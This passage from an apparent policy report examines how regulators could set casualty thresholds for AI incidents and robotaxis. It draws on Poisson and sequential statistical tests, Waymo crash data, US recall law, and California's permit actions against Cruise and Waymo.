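The framework escalated five of the ten incidents, assigned two to a lower "alert" level and discarded three. The five were a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign, a flood of non-consensual sexual deepfakes, psychological harm from chatbots, a Russian influence campaign, and an attempt to feed propaganda into AI training data. In one discarded case, a user carried out a school shooting after OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations, and OpenAI allegedly didn't alert the authorities. Gomez and colleagues discarded it because they saw the AI as a missed chance to detect the attack rather than a cause of it, though a system-in-use test could have counted every victim.

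The framework worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear chain of causes. Psychological harm was much harder to assess because nobody could say whether a particular conversation had caused it, and the harm from a single conversation was rarely severe enough to count on its own. The deepfakes, which peaked at about 6,700 images an hour, raised the same difficulty. Both cases qualified only because the fourth criterion let the assessors combine many small harms.

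Most AI rules have no step for adding together casualties from separate incidents with the same cause. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident, so 51 separate suicides would not reach it. EU rules for banks and other financial firms do better because they require firms to add together computer failures with the same root cause.

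The chatbot result is tentative because the escalation rested partly on the assessors' judgement. When the team applied the severity scale's numerical descriptions, neither the chatbot case nor the deepfakes reached the fourth level in any single category of harm. Both scored three in several categories, but the scale has no way to combine those scores. The same team designed the framework, chose the incidents and scored them, so the exercise shows where such rules fail but can't measure how often.

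### Monitoring changes in a rate

Combining cases doesn't solve the problem of what Gomez's team calls "standing conditions", which are continuing, mostly low-level harms across a large population with no clear beginning or end. An event-based rule applied to such harms is triggered either all the time or never.

One proposal is to monitor the rate of harm and respond when it changes abnormally. Banks already treat fraud this way. They expect some losses every month and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. For chatbots, regulators and companies would agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and decide how large or long an increase must be to require action. If the share of users showing signs of psychosis or mania rose from 0.07% to 0.10% after a model update, that could trigger a response without anyone having to prove what caused a particular breakdown.

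The starting figure comes from the same OpenAI release as the 0.15%. Gomez and colleagues put it at about 500,000 people a week and say it includes suicidal ideation, but OpenAI gave it for psychosis and mania only. The slip illustrates their own point about categories. Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential" instead, and found a severe form in fewer than one in 1,000 of the interactions it studied. Nobody can combine or compare the two companies' figures. Both also come from one-off studies, whereas monitoring needs a continuous series.

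A workable baseline needs far more data than public incident records contain, and developers hold most of it. Gomez and Machado write in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some harms leave no trace in any developer's systems, such as certain influence campaigns that intelligence agencies and journalists uncovered. Companies would also have a reason to conceal harms, since they would be measuring a rate that could count against them. Even an honest company's figures would jump when it improved its detection software or attracted a younger audience.

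Even with better data, a rule that looks only for changes would miss a chatbot that had harmed people at a steady rate since its launch, because that harm would be part of its baseline. To detect it, a regulator would need an outside comparison, such as similar people who don't use the chatbot or a rival chatbot with a lower rate of harm.

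## Choosing the number: false alarms, missed dangers and exposure

Even if a regulator attributes every death correctly, the total depends partly on luck. A safe fleet can have two fatal crashes in one month, while a dangerous fleet can go a year without any. Any threshold therefore risks both revoking approval for a safe system (false revocation) and keeping a dangerous one in use (missed danger). For a given amount of driving, lowering the threshold causes more false revocations but fewer missed dangers.

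### The Poisson model

Statisticians often describe rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. It needs only the expected number of events, *m*, which for road deaths is the death rate multiplied by the miles driven. The probability of exactly *k* deaths is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! is 1). The probability of no deaths at all is e^(−m).

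Suppose human driving leads to 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, and a robotaxi fleet has driven 270 million miles, about as far as the US company Waymo had driven without human drivers by June 2026. At the human rate, there would be 3.24 deaths on average over this distance. A system twice as safe would average 1.62, and one twice as dangerous 6.48.

| Deaths that trigger revocation | False revocation (system twice as safe as humans) | Missed danger (system twice as dangerous) |
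|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 48% | 1% |
| 3 | 22% | 4% |
| 4 | 8% | 11% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 23% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 37% |

A threshold of one death almost certainly catches the dangerous system, but it also removes the safer one four times out of five. A threshold of five rarely removes the safer system but misses the dangerous one almost a quarter of the time. No threshold in the table keeps both errors below 5%, because 270 million miles is too short to separate the two systems that well.

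China's limit of one death is less harsh than it appears in the first row, because its attribution test excludes many crashes and the pilot fleets are small. The safer system would have about a 0.6% chance of a fatal crash of any kind over one million miles.

The human fatality rate varies by year and by state. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) gives 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles for 2021, 1.19 for 2024 and a projected 1.10 for 2025. It projects 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, though first-quarter rates are usually lower than those for the rest of the year. In that quarter, the rate was 0.47 in Minnesota and 1.60 in Mississippi.

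The human rate also depends on which statistics are used. The National Safety Council (NSC), a non-profit, publishes a separate series from NHTSA's. NSC's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12 for that half-year, 3.4% lower than a year earlier. That implies about 1.16 for the first half of 2025, compared with NHTSA's 1.05 for the same period. A rule that refers to "the human rate" should therefore name the series, place and year, and specify whether the benchmark changes as human driving gets safer.

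### The same limit at a billion miles

A fixed lifetime limit eventually removes any system that people use enough. The system that is twice as safe as human drivers has a 2.5% chance of reaching the limit of five deaths within 270 million miles. Over one billion miles, it averages six deaths and the chance rises to 71%, even though the system is no more dangerous per mile.

A system can also look worse in raw incident counts because it is used more. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared reported incidents with 23.4 million autonomous miles driven in California between December 2020 and November 2024. The count and the rate per mile moved in different directions, which suggests that more driving, rather than greater risk, explained the counts. Neither trend was statistically significant, and some of the incidents happened outside California.

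A regulator could start a new count every month or year, but each new count brings another chance of a false alarm. If each monthly count has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a safe fleet has a 46% chance of at least one within a year. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes the same problem in medicine, where researchers analyze data repeatedly as they arrive and need a test that accounts for all the analyses together.

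### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed such a test, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. It compares two possible rates and measures how much better one explains the data so far. Here the rates are 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles (twice as safe as human drivers) and 2.4 (twice as dangerous).

After *n* deaths in *t* hundred million miles, the ratio of the two Poisson probabilities is

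L = (2.4 ÷ 0.6)^n × e^(−(2.4 − 0.6)t) = 4^n × e^(−1.8t)

Every death multiplies L by 4, and every mile without one reduces it slightly. The regulator revokes the authorisation if L gets high enough and clears the system if L gets low enough. Wald's limits follow from the error rates the regulator accepts. With 5% false revocation and 20% missed danger, they are:

- Revoke when L reaches (1 − 0.20) ÷ 0.05 = 16.
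- Clear when L falls to 0.20 ÷ (1 − 0.05), or about 0.21.

Since 16 is 4 × 4, two deaths would be enough only if they happened before the fleet had driven at all. Every 77 million miles driven divides L by 4, which cancels out one death. Three deaths are therefore enough only if the third comes within 77 million miles of the start, four only if the fourth comes within 154 million, and so on.

| Deaths so far | Revoke if the latest death came within | Clear after |
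|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 87 million miles |
| 1 | – | 164 million miles |
| 2 | – | 241 million miles |
| 3 | 77 million miles | 318 million miles |
| 4 | 154 million miles | 395 million miles |
| 5 | 231 million miles | 472 million miles |

Between the two limits, the fleet keeps driving and the test continues. Wald's formulas are slightly approximate because a death can push L well past 16. An exact calculation gives a false revocation rate of 3% and a missed danger rate of 20%. A fixed limit of five deaths over 270 million miles has similar error rates, but the sequential test needs only about 150 million miles on average to reach a decision.

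The test gives no such guarantee for systems between the two rates. It would revoke approval for a system exactly as safe as human drivers about 27% of the time and clear the system otherwise. A legislature that considers human-level safety unacceptable would have to choose a stricter pair of rates, and the test would then require more miles.

### Choosing the error rates

Accepting four times as much missed danger as false revocation may seem backwards. If people would otherwise drive themselves, leaving the dangerous system on the road causes 1.2 extra deaths for every 100 million miles it drives, compared with 0.6 for every 100 million miles the safer system would have driven if it hadn't been falsely revoked.

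The right casualty threshold depends on how many dangerous systems get through approval, so it can be more lenient where approval is strict. Suppose nine out of ten approved systems are of the safer kind. False revocations then cause 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.027 deaths per 100 million miles, and missed dangers cause 0.1 × 0.20 × 1.2 = 0.024, so the two errors do about equal harm. If only half of the approved systems were of the safer kind, missed dangers would cause eight times as many deaths as false revocations, and the regulator should make revocation easier.

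### How vaccine monitoring adapts the test

Wald's test requires the regulator to specify a dangerous rate in advance, and its results are sensitive to that choice. Vaccine researchers rarely know whether a side effect would double a risk or multiply it by ten. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a monitoring project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), therefore uses a variant called the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT.

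Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, explain how it works. At each look, researchers compare the number of adverse events, *c*, with the number they would expect if the vaccine added no risk, *μ*. In place of a fixed dangerous rate, they use whichever higher rate fits the data best, which is simply *c*/*μ* times the normal one. When *c* is above *μ*, the logarithm of the ratio is

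LLR = (μ − c) + c × ln(c ÷ μ)

The researchers declare a signal if this value reaches a critical level, and they stop monitoring if *μ* reaches a preset maximum first. They calculate the critical level so that the chance of a false signal across all the checks in the monitoring period is 5%.

In its basic form, MaxSPRT can produce a signal after a single event. Suppose a regulator applied it to robotaxis, using the human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles as the normal rate, and monitored them until human drivers would have had ten deaths (833 million miles). One death in roughly the first million miles would produce a signal. Kulldorff and Silva recommend requiring a minimum of three to six events before a signal, which lowers the critical level for all later events. With a minimum of three, the fleet would lose its authorisation after three deaths within 39 million miles, four within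 70 million or five within 107 million.

Waiting for a third death also raises the chance of detecting a doubled risk during this period from 69% to 73%, according to the tables from Kulldorff and Silva, and slightly shortens the average time to a signal. But detection is still slow. By the time of a signal, a system twice as dangerous as human drivers would, on average, have travelled about 340 million miles and killed about eight people. A system four times as dangerous would have travelled about 110 million miles and killed about five.

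The two tests also place the burden of proof differently. MaxSPRT starts from the assumption that a system is as safe as human drivers and rejects it only if the deaths are strong enough evidence against it, while Wald's test in the earlier example compares how well the deaths fit a safer system and a more dangerous one. A regulator that required robotaxis to be twice as safe as human drivers could set the normal rate in MaxSPRT to 0.6, half the human death rate per mile.

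MaxSPRT has performed reasonably well on real data. According to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, a trial on the records of about eight million insured Americans found the known risks of four out of five drugs and produced no signals for two control drugs. However, vaccine researchers treat a signal as a reason to investigate. For example, *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* used further analyses to test whether each signal held under other assumptions.

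They have good reason to be cautious. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early test in which an older whooping-cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, although earlier studies had found the opposite. The rate of recorded seizures had changed sharply over time, probably because data collection had improved. With an automatic trigger, nobody has a chance to catch such a mistake before the system loses its authorisation.

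Later corrections cause a similar problem. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* explains that the risk of false signals increases when counted events later turn out not to be real, but not when events that earlier analyses missed are added. If police attribute a death to a robotaxi and then withdraw the finding, approval may already have been revoked. A rule could reduce this risk by counting only final findings, but revocation would then come months later.

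### RAND's estimates and today's mileage

In 2016, it seemed impossible to drive automated cars far enough to judge their safety by the number of deaths in crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to prove their safety. They used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and a confidence level of 95%.

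| What the cars would have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Their own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| A rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from the Poisson formula. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have no deaths over that distance only 5% of the time, since e^(−3) is about 0.05. Wald's test can clear a system after 87 million miles because it only has to distinguish between two rates that differ by a factor of four, and it allows a 20% chance of missing the dangerous one.

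*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticized RAND and others for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposed a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism is right about small counts but has little effect on RAND's largest estimates, which involve about a hundred deaths.

The biggest change since then is the size of the fleets. Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night, which would have needed 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. According to Waymo (2026), its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 and 271.3 million by the end of June. At that pace, about 17 million miles a month, Waymo would cover 275 million miles in 16 months. The 11 billion miles would still take over 50 years, although the fleet is growing quickly.

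### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo publishes its crash rates next to a human benchmark. Over the 271.3 million miles, its cars had 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes with a serious or fatal injury, the rate was 0.01, 95% lower than the human rate of 0.21. Waymo's cars had about three of these more serious crashes, and human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. By the exact Poisson method, three crashes are compatible with a true average of 0.6 to 8.8, so luck can't explain the difference.

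The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault and leaves out freeways. Waymo takes the human figures from police records in the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that drivers never report to the police, but makes no such correction for serious injuries. Waymo counts a serious injury only if it can obtain a police report confirming the injury, so its count may miss a few.

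Independent researchers have found similar results. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same areas. The researchers read the crash reports themselves to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The results rely on Waymo's own mileage figures.

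Comparing autonomous vehicles with a stricter human benchmark has made little difference so far. An insurance study covering 25.3 million miles, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), found 92% fewer injury claims for autonomous vehicles than for all human-driven vehicles, and 90% fewer than for the latest human-driven models with modern driver assistance.

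The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because, it says, it hasn't driven enough miles for a meaningful test. A fleet no safer than human drivers, with the national rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, would have at most one death in 270 million miles about 17% of the time.

That rate isn't quite comparable with a robotaxi company's, because the two count deaths differently. When two cars collide and one person dies, national statistics record one death over the miles of both cars, while a robotaxi company counts the death against its own miles alone. A fair human benchmark has to count every vehicle involved in a fatal crash. On non-freeway roads in the areas where Waymo operates, Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 such vehicles in 222 billion human-driven miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles.

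With this benchmark, a fleet no safer than human drivers would average about six fatal crashes over 270 million miles. It would have at most one about 2% of the time, and at most two about 6% of the time. A single crash could therefore determine whether the fleet is judged safer than human drivers at the usual 5% significance level.

At least one death in this period is hard to classify. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo as it turned into a car park, and the motorcyclist was thrown into the path of another car. The death counts under a system-in-use test but probably not under a fault test. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a similar case in Dallas in August 2026, just after the period ended. In Wald's test, including or excluding one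 such death shifts the result as much as 77 million miles of driving, which Waymo covers in four or five months.

### Software updates and new routes

The Poisson calculations so far assume a constant death rate, but a software update can change that rate overnight. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warned that Waymo's continual changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles already driven.

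Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions because each version alone has too few. The combined figure fairly reflects Waymo's overall effect, but it can hide a recent decline in safety. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes both at the end of March and at the end of June 2026. If the injury crash rate had doubled between those dates, the June figure would still have been about 79%.

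Restarting the count with every version has the opposite problem, because the regulator would almost never have enough evidence against any single version. If a fleet drives 17 million miles a month and gets a new version monthly, even a version twice as dangerous as human drivers has less than a 1% chance of causing three deaths before the next one replaces it.

A better method is to run Wald's test continuously and never let L fall below 1, so that a long safe record can't hide a dangerous update. Quality control engineers call this a cumulative sum chart. With the same numbers as before, three deaths within any stretch of 77 million miles would lead to revocation, no matter how safely the fleet had driven earlier. A system twice as dangerous as human drivers would keep its authorisation for about 160 million miles on average, and one twice as safe for about 2.4 billion. Because even the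 safer system would eventually lose its authorisation, the rule needs a workable way to restore it.

New routes also change the human benchmark. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of Phoenix where Waymo operates and 6.71 in its parts of San Francisco. If a company moved its cars from Phoenix to San Francisco, a fixed limit per mile would become more than three times as strict relative to human drivers. MaxSPRT avoids this by measuring exposure in expected events rather than miles. The regulator would add up the deaths expected with human drivers on each type of road and in each city, then compare the fleet's deaths with that total.

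This works only if comparable human data exist, and a new area provides little evidence at first. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in the Atlanta area, where it had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have averaged about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and about 15% of the time they would have had none. Results from older areas aren't a reliable substitute. Waymo, for example, had a long record on city streets and still had the problems that led California to bar its driverless cars from freeways in November 2026.

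### Several deaths in one crash

The Poisson model also assumes that deaths are independent, but people in the same car often die together. Suppose every fatal crash killed two people and the average number of deaths stayed the same. With a limit of five deaths over 270 million miles, the chance of wrongly revoking the safer system's approval would rise from 2.5% to 5%, and the chance of missing a danger from 23% to 37%. Both errors become more likely because the same average number of deaths comes from half as many independent crashes.

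Counting fatal crashes instead of deaths makes the counted events independent again and prevents a single minibus crash from using up the whole limit. However, the rule would then treat a crash that killed eight people the same as one that killed one person, so a regulator might want a separate trigger for very severe crashes. A fault that made many cars crash on the same day would break the assumption of independence whether the rule counted crashes or deaths.

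### Counting injuries instead

Injuries provide evidence much sooner than deaths. Wald's test depends on the number of events expected of human drivers, so the same pair of rates and error probabilities can be applied to Waymo's benchmark of 0.21 serious or fatal crashes per million miles. A fleet would lose its authorisation after three such crashes within 4.4 million miles, and the test would clear it after 4.9 million miles without one. Waymo drives 4.9 million miles in about nine days, but takes five months to drive the 87 million miles that the test needs when it counts only deaths.

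Minor injuries are even more frequent, but their count depends more on which crashes are attributed to the AI system. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes involving driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was injured or an airbag deployed. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. It found only a handful in which the Waymo might have been at fault, mostly because it had stopped in a bad place. The human benchmark needs to count crashes the same way as the limit does, including blameless drivers if the limit covers all 78 crashes and only drivers at fault if it covers just the handful.

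Empty cars also lower injury counts. About half of the driverless Waymos in the more serious crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) studied crashes that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Someone was hurt in 66% of those involving human drivers and 28% of those involving driverless cars, or 44% when the driverless car was occupied. Empty cars therefore explained about 42% of the gap between human drivers and driverless cars. They probably explain less of Waymo's overall advantage, because Waymo also has 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deploys, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

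An injury count's greatest weakness is that it may not predict deaths. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about 18 injury crashes for every serious or fatal one, while Waymo has about 60. Jang also found that driverless cars have a different mix of crashes, with relatively few that involve only one vehicle or a turn across oncoming traffic. A regulator therefore can't estimate a fleet's deaths by applying the human ratio to its injuries. Doing so would probably overestimate Waymo's deaths, but a system that avoided most minor collisions and occasionally failed at high speed could pass an injury test yet kill more people than human drivers do.

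## Vehicle recalls and driving permits in the United States

US regulators can act against a dangerous car under recall law or permit law. Neither contains a casualty threshold, so regulators don't have to wait for statistics on deaths or injuries. Recall law lets the federal agency NHTSA make a manufacturer repair a safety defect. Permit law lets a state stop a company from running automated cars on its roads. Only permit law involves an authorisation, because the federal government doesn't approve car models before sale. Manufacturers themselves certify that their cars meet federal standards.

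### When a defect is an unreasonable risk

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 requires manufacturers to tell owners about safety defects, and since 1974 it has also required them to fix those defects for free. The Act defines safety as protection against "unreasonable risk of accidents" arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury in an accident. Congress did not set a threshold number of accidents or casualties, so the courts had to decide how much evidence the government needs.

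They did so mostly in disputes with General Motors (GM). The first concerned a wheel, fitted to about 200,000 pickup trucks, that could fail suddenly. In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a vehicle or part is defective if it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes abuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as poor maintenance, but failures from ordinary age and wear don't count. If a part is meant to last as long as the vehicle, the government doesn't have to explain why it fails.

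The court set no figure for "significant", which depends on the part and the circumstances. In a later case on GM cars, *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said the number of failures only has to be more than trivial and can be a small share of the vehicles. In the wheels case, the government had statements from 160 owners reporting 436 failures, about one for every 1,900 wheels. The appeals court still overturned an early judgment against GM because the company deserved a chance to prove that owners had overloaded their trucks in ways it couldn't have foreseen.

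The second dispute was about injuries. The pitman arm, a steering part in 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs, could snap and leave the driver without steering. GM had sold six times as many replacement arms for these models as for those of neighbouring years. But it argued that the arms broke only in low-speed manoeuvres such as parking, and that nobody had reported a resulting death or injury. One of its experts forecast that broken arms in the about 40,000 cars still on the road would cause two injuries over the cars' remaining life, with a less than 1% chance of any death.

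The trial judge accepted this argument, but the D.C. Circuit rejected it in a few sentences in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977). The court held that three undisputed facts proved an unreasonable risk: the high sales of replacements, the failures while people were driving, and the resulting loss of control. Judge Leventhal, who dissented in part, wanted a new trial at which GM could try to show with better data that the failures were harmless. Even he wrote that if the cars had been nearly new, the government could have won "without waiting to see how many people would be hurt or killed".

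GM made a similar argument about a carburettor that could leak fuel and start engine fires, and the D.C. Circuit rejected it too. The trial court had said that a defect need not have caused a collision or death, or be expected to cause one. The advocacy group Center for Auto Safety reproduces the trial court's ruling in *United States v. General Motors (Defective Quadrajet Carburetors)*.

Under recall law, the decision to recall a vehicle therefore depends on failures rather than casualties, and more on the kind of failure than on the number. A few hundred broken steering arms can justify a recall, but the same number of broken radios probably can't.

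### From a complaint to a recall

The legal standard is demanding for manufacturers, but enforcing it can take years. The wheels case began in September 1968, when the consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote to NHTSA's predecessor about a crash that injured someone. GM told investigators that it knew of 53 wheel failures, which it blamed on overloading. In May 1969 it began warning owners about heavy loads, and that October it offered to replace the wheels on about 50,000 trucks that had campers or other special bodies.

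The agency accepted the offer but kept investigating the other 150,000 trucks. It found 98 failures among them and in November 1970 ordered GM to notify their owners. GM refused, both sides went to court, and the appeals court sent the case back for further proceedings in 1975, more than six years after Nader's letter.

Today, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) screens complaints and crash reports, opens a preliminary evaluation if it suspects a defect, and moves on to a more detailed engineering analysis if the evidence supports that suspicion. It can then ask the manufacturer for a recall. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA must hold a public meeting before it can order one, and may need a court to enforce the order. Few cases reach that stage, because manufacturers usually agree to recall the vehicles. A manufacturer that determines its vehicles have a safety defect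 must report it to NHTSA within five working days.

That deadline is of little use if the company doesn't recognise the defect or won't admit it. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small GM cars could slip out of position while the car was moving, for instance when a heavy key ring pulled on it. The engine and power steering then cut out, and the airbags stopped working. GM engineers had seen the switch slip before the Cobalt went on sale in 2004, but the company treated stalling as an inconvenience rather than a danger.

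In November 2004 a man died in Texas when his fiancée's Saturn Ion, which had the same switch, left the road. She pleaded guilty to criminally negligent homicide, and a judge didn't clear her until 2014. In 2006 a GM engineer approved a stronger switch without giving it a new part number, which misled colleagues who were trying to explain why older cars crashed differently. In 2007 an NHTSA official proposed an investigation, citing four fatal crashes in which airbags had failed to deploy. A panel at the agency rejected the proposal because the cars' record didn't stand out from that of similar models.

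GM finally began a recall in February 2014 and soon extended it to 2.6 million cars. It initially linked 13 deaths to the switch, but its compensation fund later accepted 124 death claims.

The GM ignition switch case is probably the best argument in US recall history for a casualty threshold. GM and NHTSA both had the power to act for years but didn't, while an automatic limit of four fatal crashes could have forced a recall in 2007. However, the rule would have had to count every crash in which the airbags failed, whatever the reason. A rule that counted only deaths already traced to the switch would have missed most of them, and one based on fault would have attributed the Texas crash to the driver. The choice of test would still have mattered in 2014, because a limit of 20 deaths would have been above GM's own count but far below the compensation fund's eventual total.

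### Why recalled cars keep running

A recall usually doesn't require anyone to stop driving, although manufacturers sometimes advise owners to park the car until it is repaired. Dealers can't sell new cars with the defect until they have repaired them. A robotaxi company owns or controls its fleet and can often fix a software defect remotely, sometimes before it has filed the recall report.

In October 2021, a driverless test car operated by the Chinese company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. Because of small rounding errors, the software had calculated that the car was in the wrong place and shut itself off, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The resulting recall covered three cars. NHTSA accepted that Pony.ai had already corrected the code and saw no need to remove the cars from the road permanently, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview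 of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The state stopped the company's driverless testing by withdrawing its permit.

### California's powers over permits

Before the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now also restrict one, for example by reducing the size of a company's fleet, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A deployment permit has no expiry date, so a company keeps it until the DMV takes it away or the company gives it up.

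The department can suspend, revoke or restrict a deployment permit through either of two procedures:

| | With 30 days' notice | With immediate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds include | Unreasonable risk of an accident, injury or death; incorrect or misleading information; failure to answer a request for information | Imminent hazard; misrepresented safety information; automated functions the company didn't disclose; an open federal recall of the driving system |
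| Hearing | Before the order takes effect, if the company asks within ten days | Within 21 days of a request, which the company must make within five days |
| During the wait | The company keeps its permit until the department decides | The order stays in force |

None of the grounds includes a number of casualties. Elsewhere, the California DMV's rules let the department demand information from a company more quickly after a death or serious injury, but the department decides whether to demand it and what to do with the answer.

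The open-recall ground for suspension partly makes up for the weakness of federal recalls. If NHTSA has an open recall of a company's driving system, California can take the affected cars off the road until the company has fixed them. Here too the department can choose whether to act, and an immediate suspension can cover only the recalled cars.

The California rules don't define "unreasonable risk", but the phrase seems to come from recall law. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department says it added "unreasonable" to one provision, about companies' plans for dealing with police and firefighters, to bring that provision closer to NHTSA's standard for investigating defects. The GM rulings could therefore help to interpret the California rules, though the department doesn't have to follow them.

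The unreasonable-risk ground for withdrawing a deployment permit refers to the company's "testing" on public roads, apparently because of a drafting error. A company could argue that this doesn't cover a commercial service, though the law firm Covington reads the rules as covering both testing and deployment. The imminent-hazard ground refers to deployment explicitly.

The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, announced a lawsuit in August to overturn the new rules for testing heavy driverless trucks, arguing that the department adopted them through a flawed process (Teamsters, 2026).

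### Cruise

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by GM, won approval in August 2023 to run a paid service around the clock in San Francisco. Within days, its cars had frozen at junctions, blocked emergency crews and collided with a fire engine. The DMV considered a suspension too drastic but had no power to impose anything milder at the time, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, leaving her with severe injuries.

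Cruise met officials the next day. The DMV said the company showed them video only up to the first stop and didn't disclose the dragging, which the department learned about from another agency. The department received the full footage on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October, three weeks after the crash. Cruise disputed the department's account. It hired a law firm, which later found that staff had tried to play the whole video at meetings with regulators, but connection problems had often interrupted it and nobody had pointed out the dragging.

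The department gave two main reasons for the suspension: the cars weren't safe for public operation, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The two are hard to separate because officials needed the missing footage to see how unsafe the car was. The first part of the video showed a robotaxi braking hard but unable to avoid a person thrown in front of it. The rest showed that the system had misidentified what it hit, an error that any other Cruise car with the same software could have made.

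In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and updated the software that controlled what they did after a collision, which dealt with the defect under recall law. But Cruise never got its California driverless permits back, although their suspension was in theory temporary, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in late 2024.

### Waymo

Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones, and the DMV responded with restrictions and corrective measures. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide and recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis. Its June recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

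The repair didn't fully work. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. A spokesman told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones with construction workers and equipment (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). The order covers commercial rides and driverless tests (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then paused its freeway rides in other states too, but continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

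Waymo told Sataua that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. The department will lift the ban only after Waymo shows that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department gave no timetable when the order became public in mid-November.

The restriction was much narrower than the Cruise suspension because Waymo's cars kept running on city streets, where the company gives more than half a million rides a week across all its markets. Under the rules in force until April 2026, the department could only have negotiated a voluntary limit, as it did with Cruise in August 2023, or suspended the whole service.

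### What a casualty threshold would have done

No casualty threshold would have stopped Waymo or Pony.ai, because nobody was hurt in the incidents that led California to act. The Cruise crash seriously injured one person, which is too few to trigger China's exit clause. That clause also applies only if the police hold the automated car mainly responsible, and a human driver started the Cruise crash.

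A limit of one serious injury, with no test of fault, would have stopped Cruise sooner than the DMV did, but it would also have stopped companies whose cars were not at fault. A higher limit would rarely be reached. The California State Assembly's paper counts seven crashes with serious injuries and two deaths reported to NHTSA for automated cars since 2021, so by June 2026 the entire US industry would have been below a combined limit of ten.

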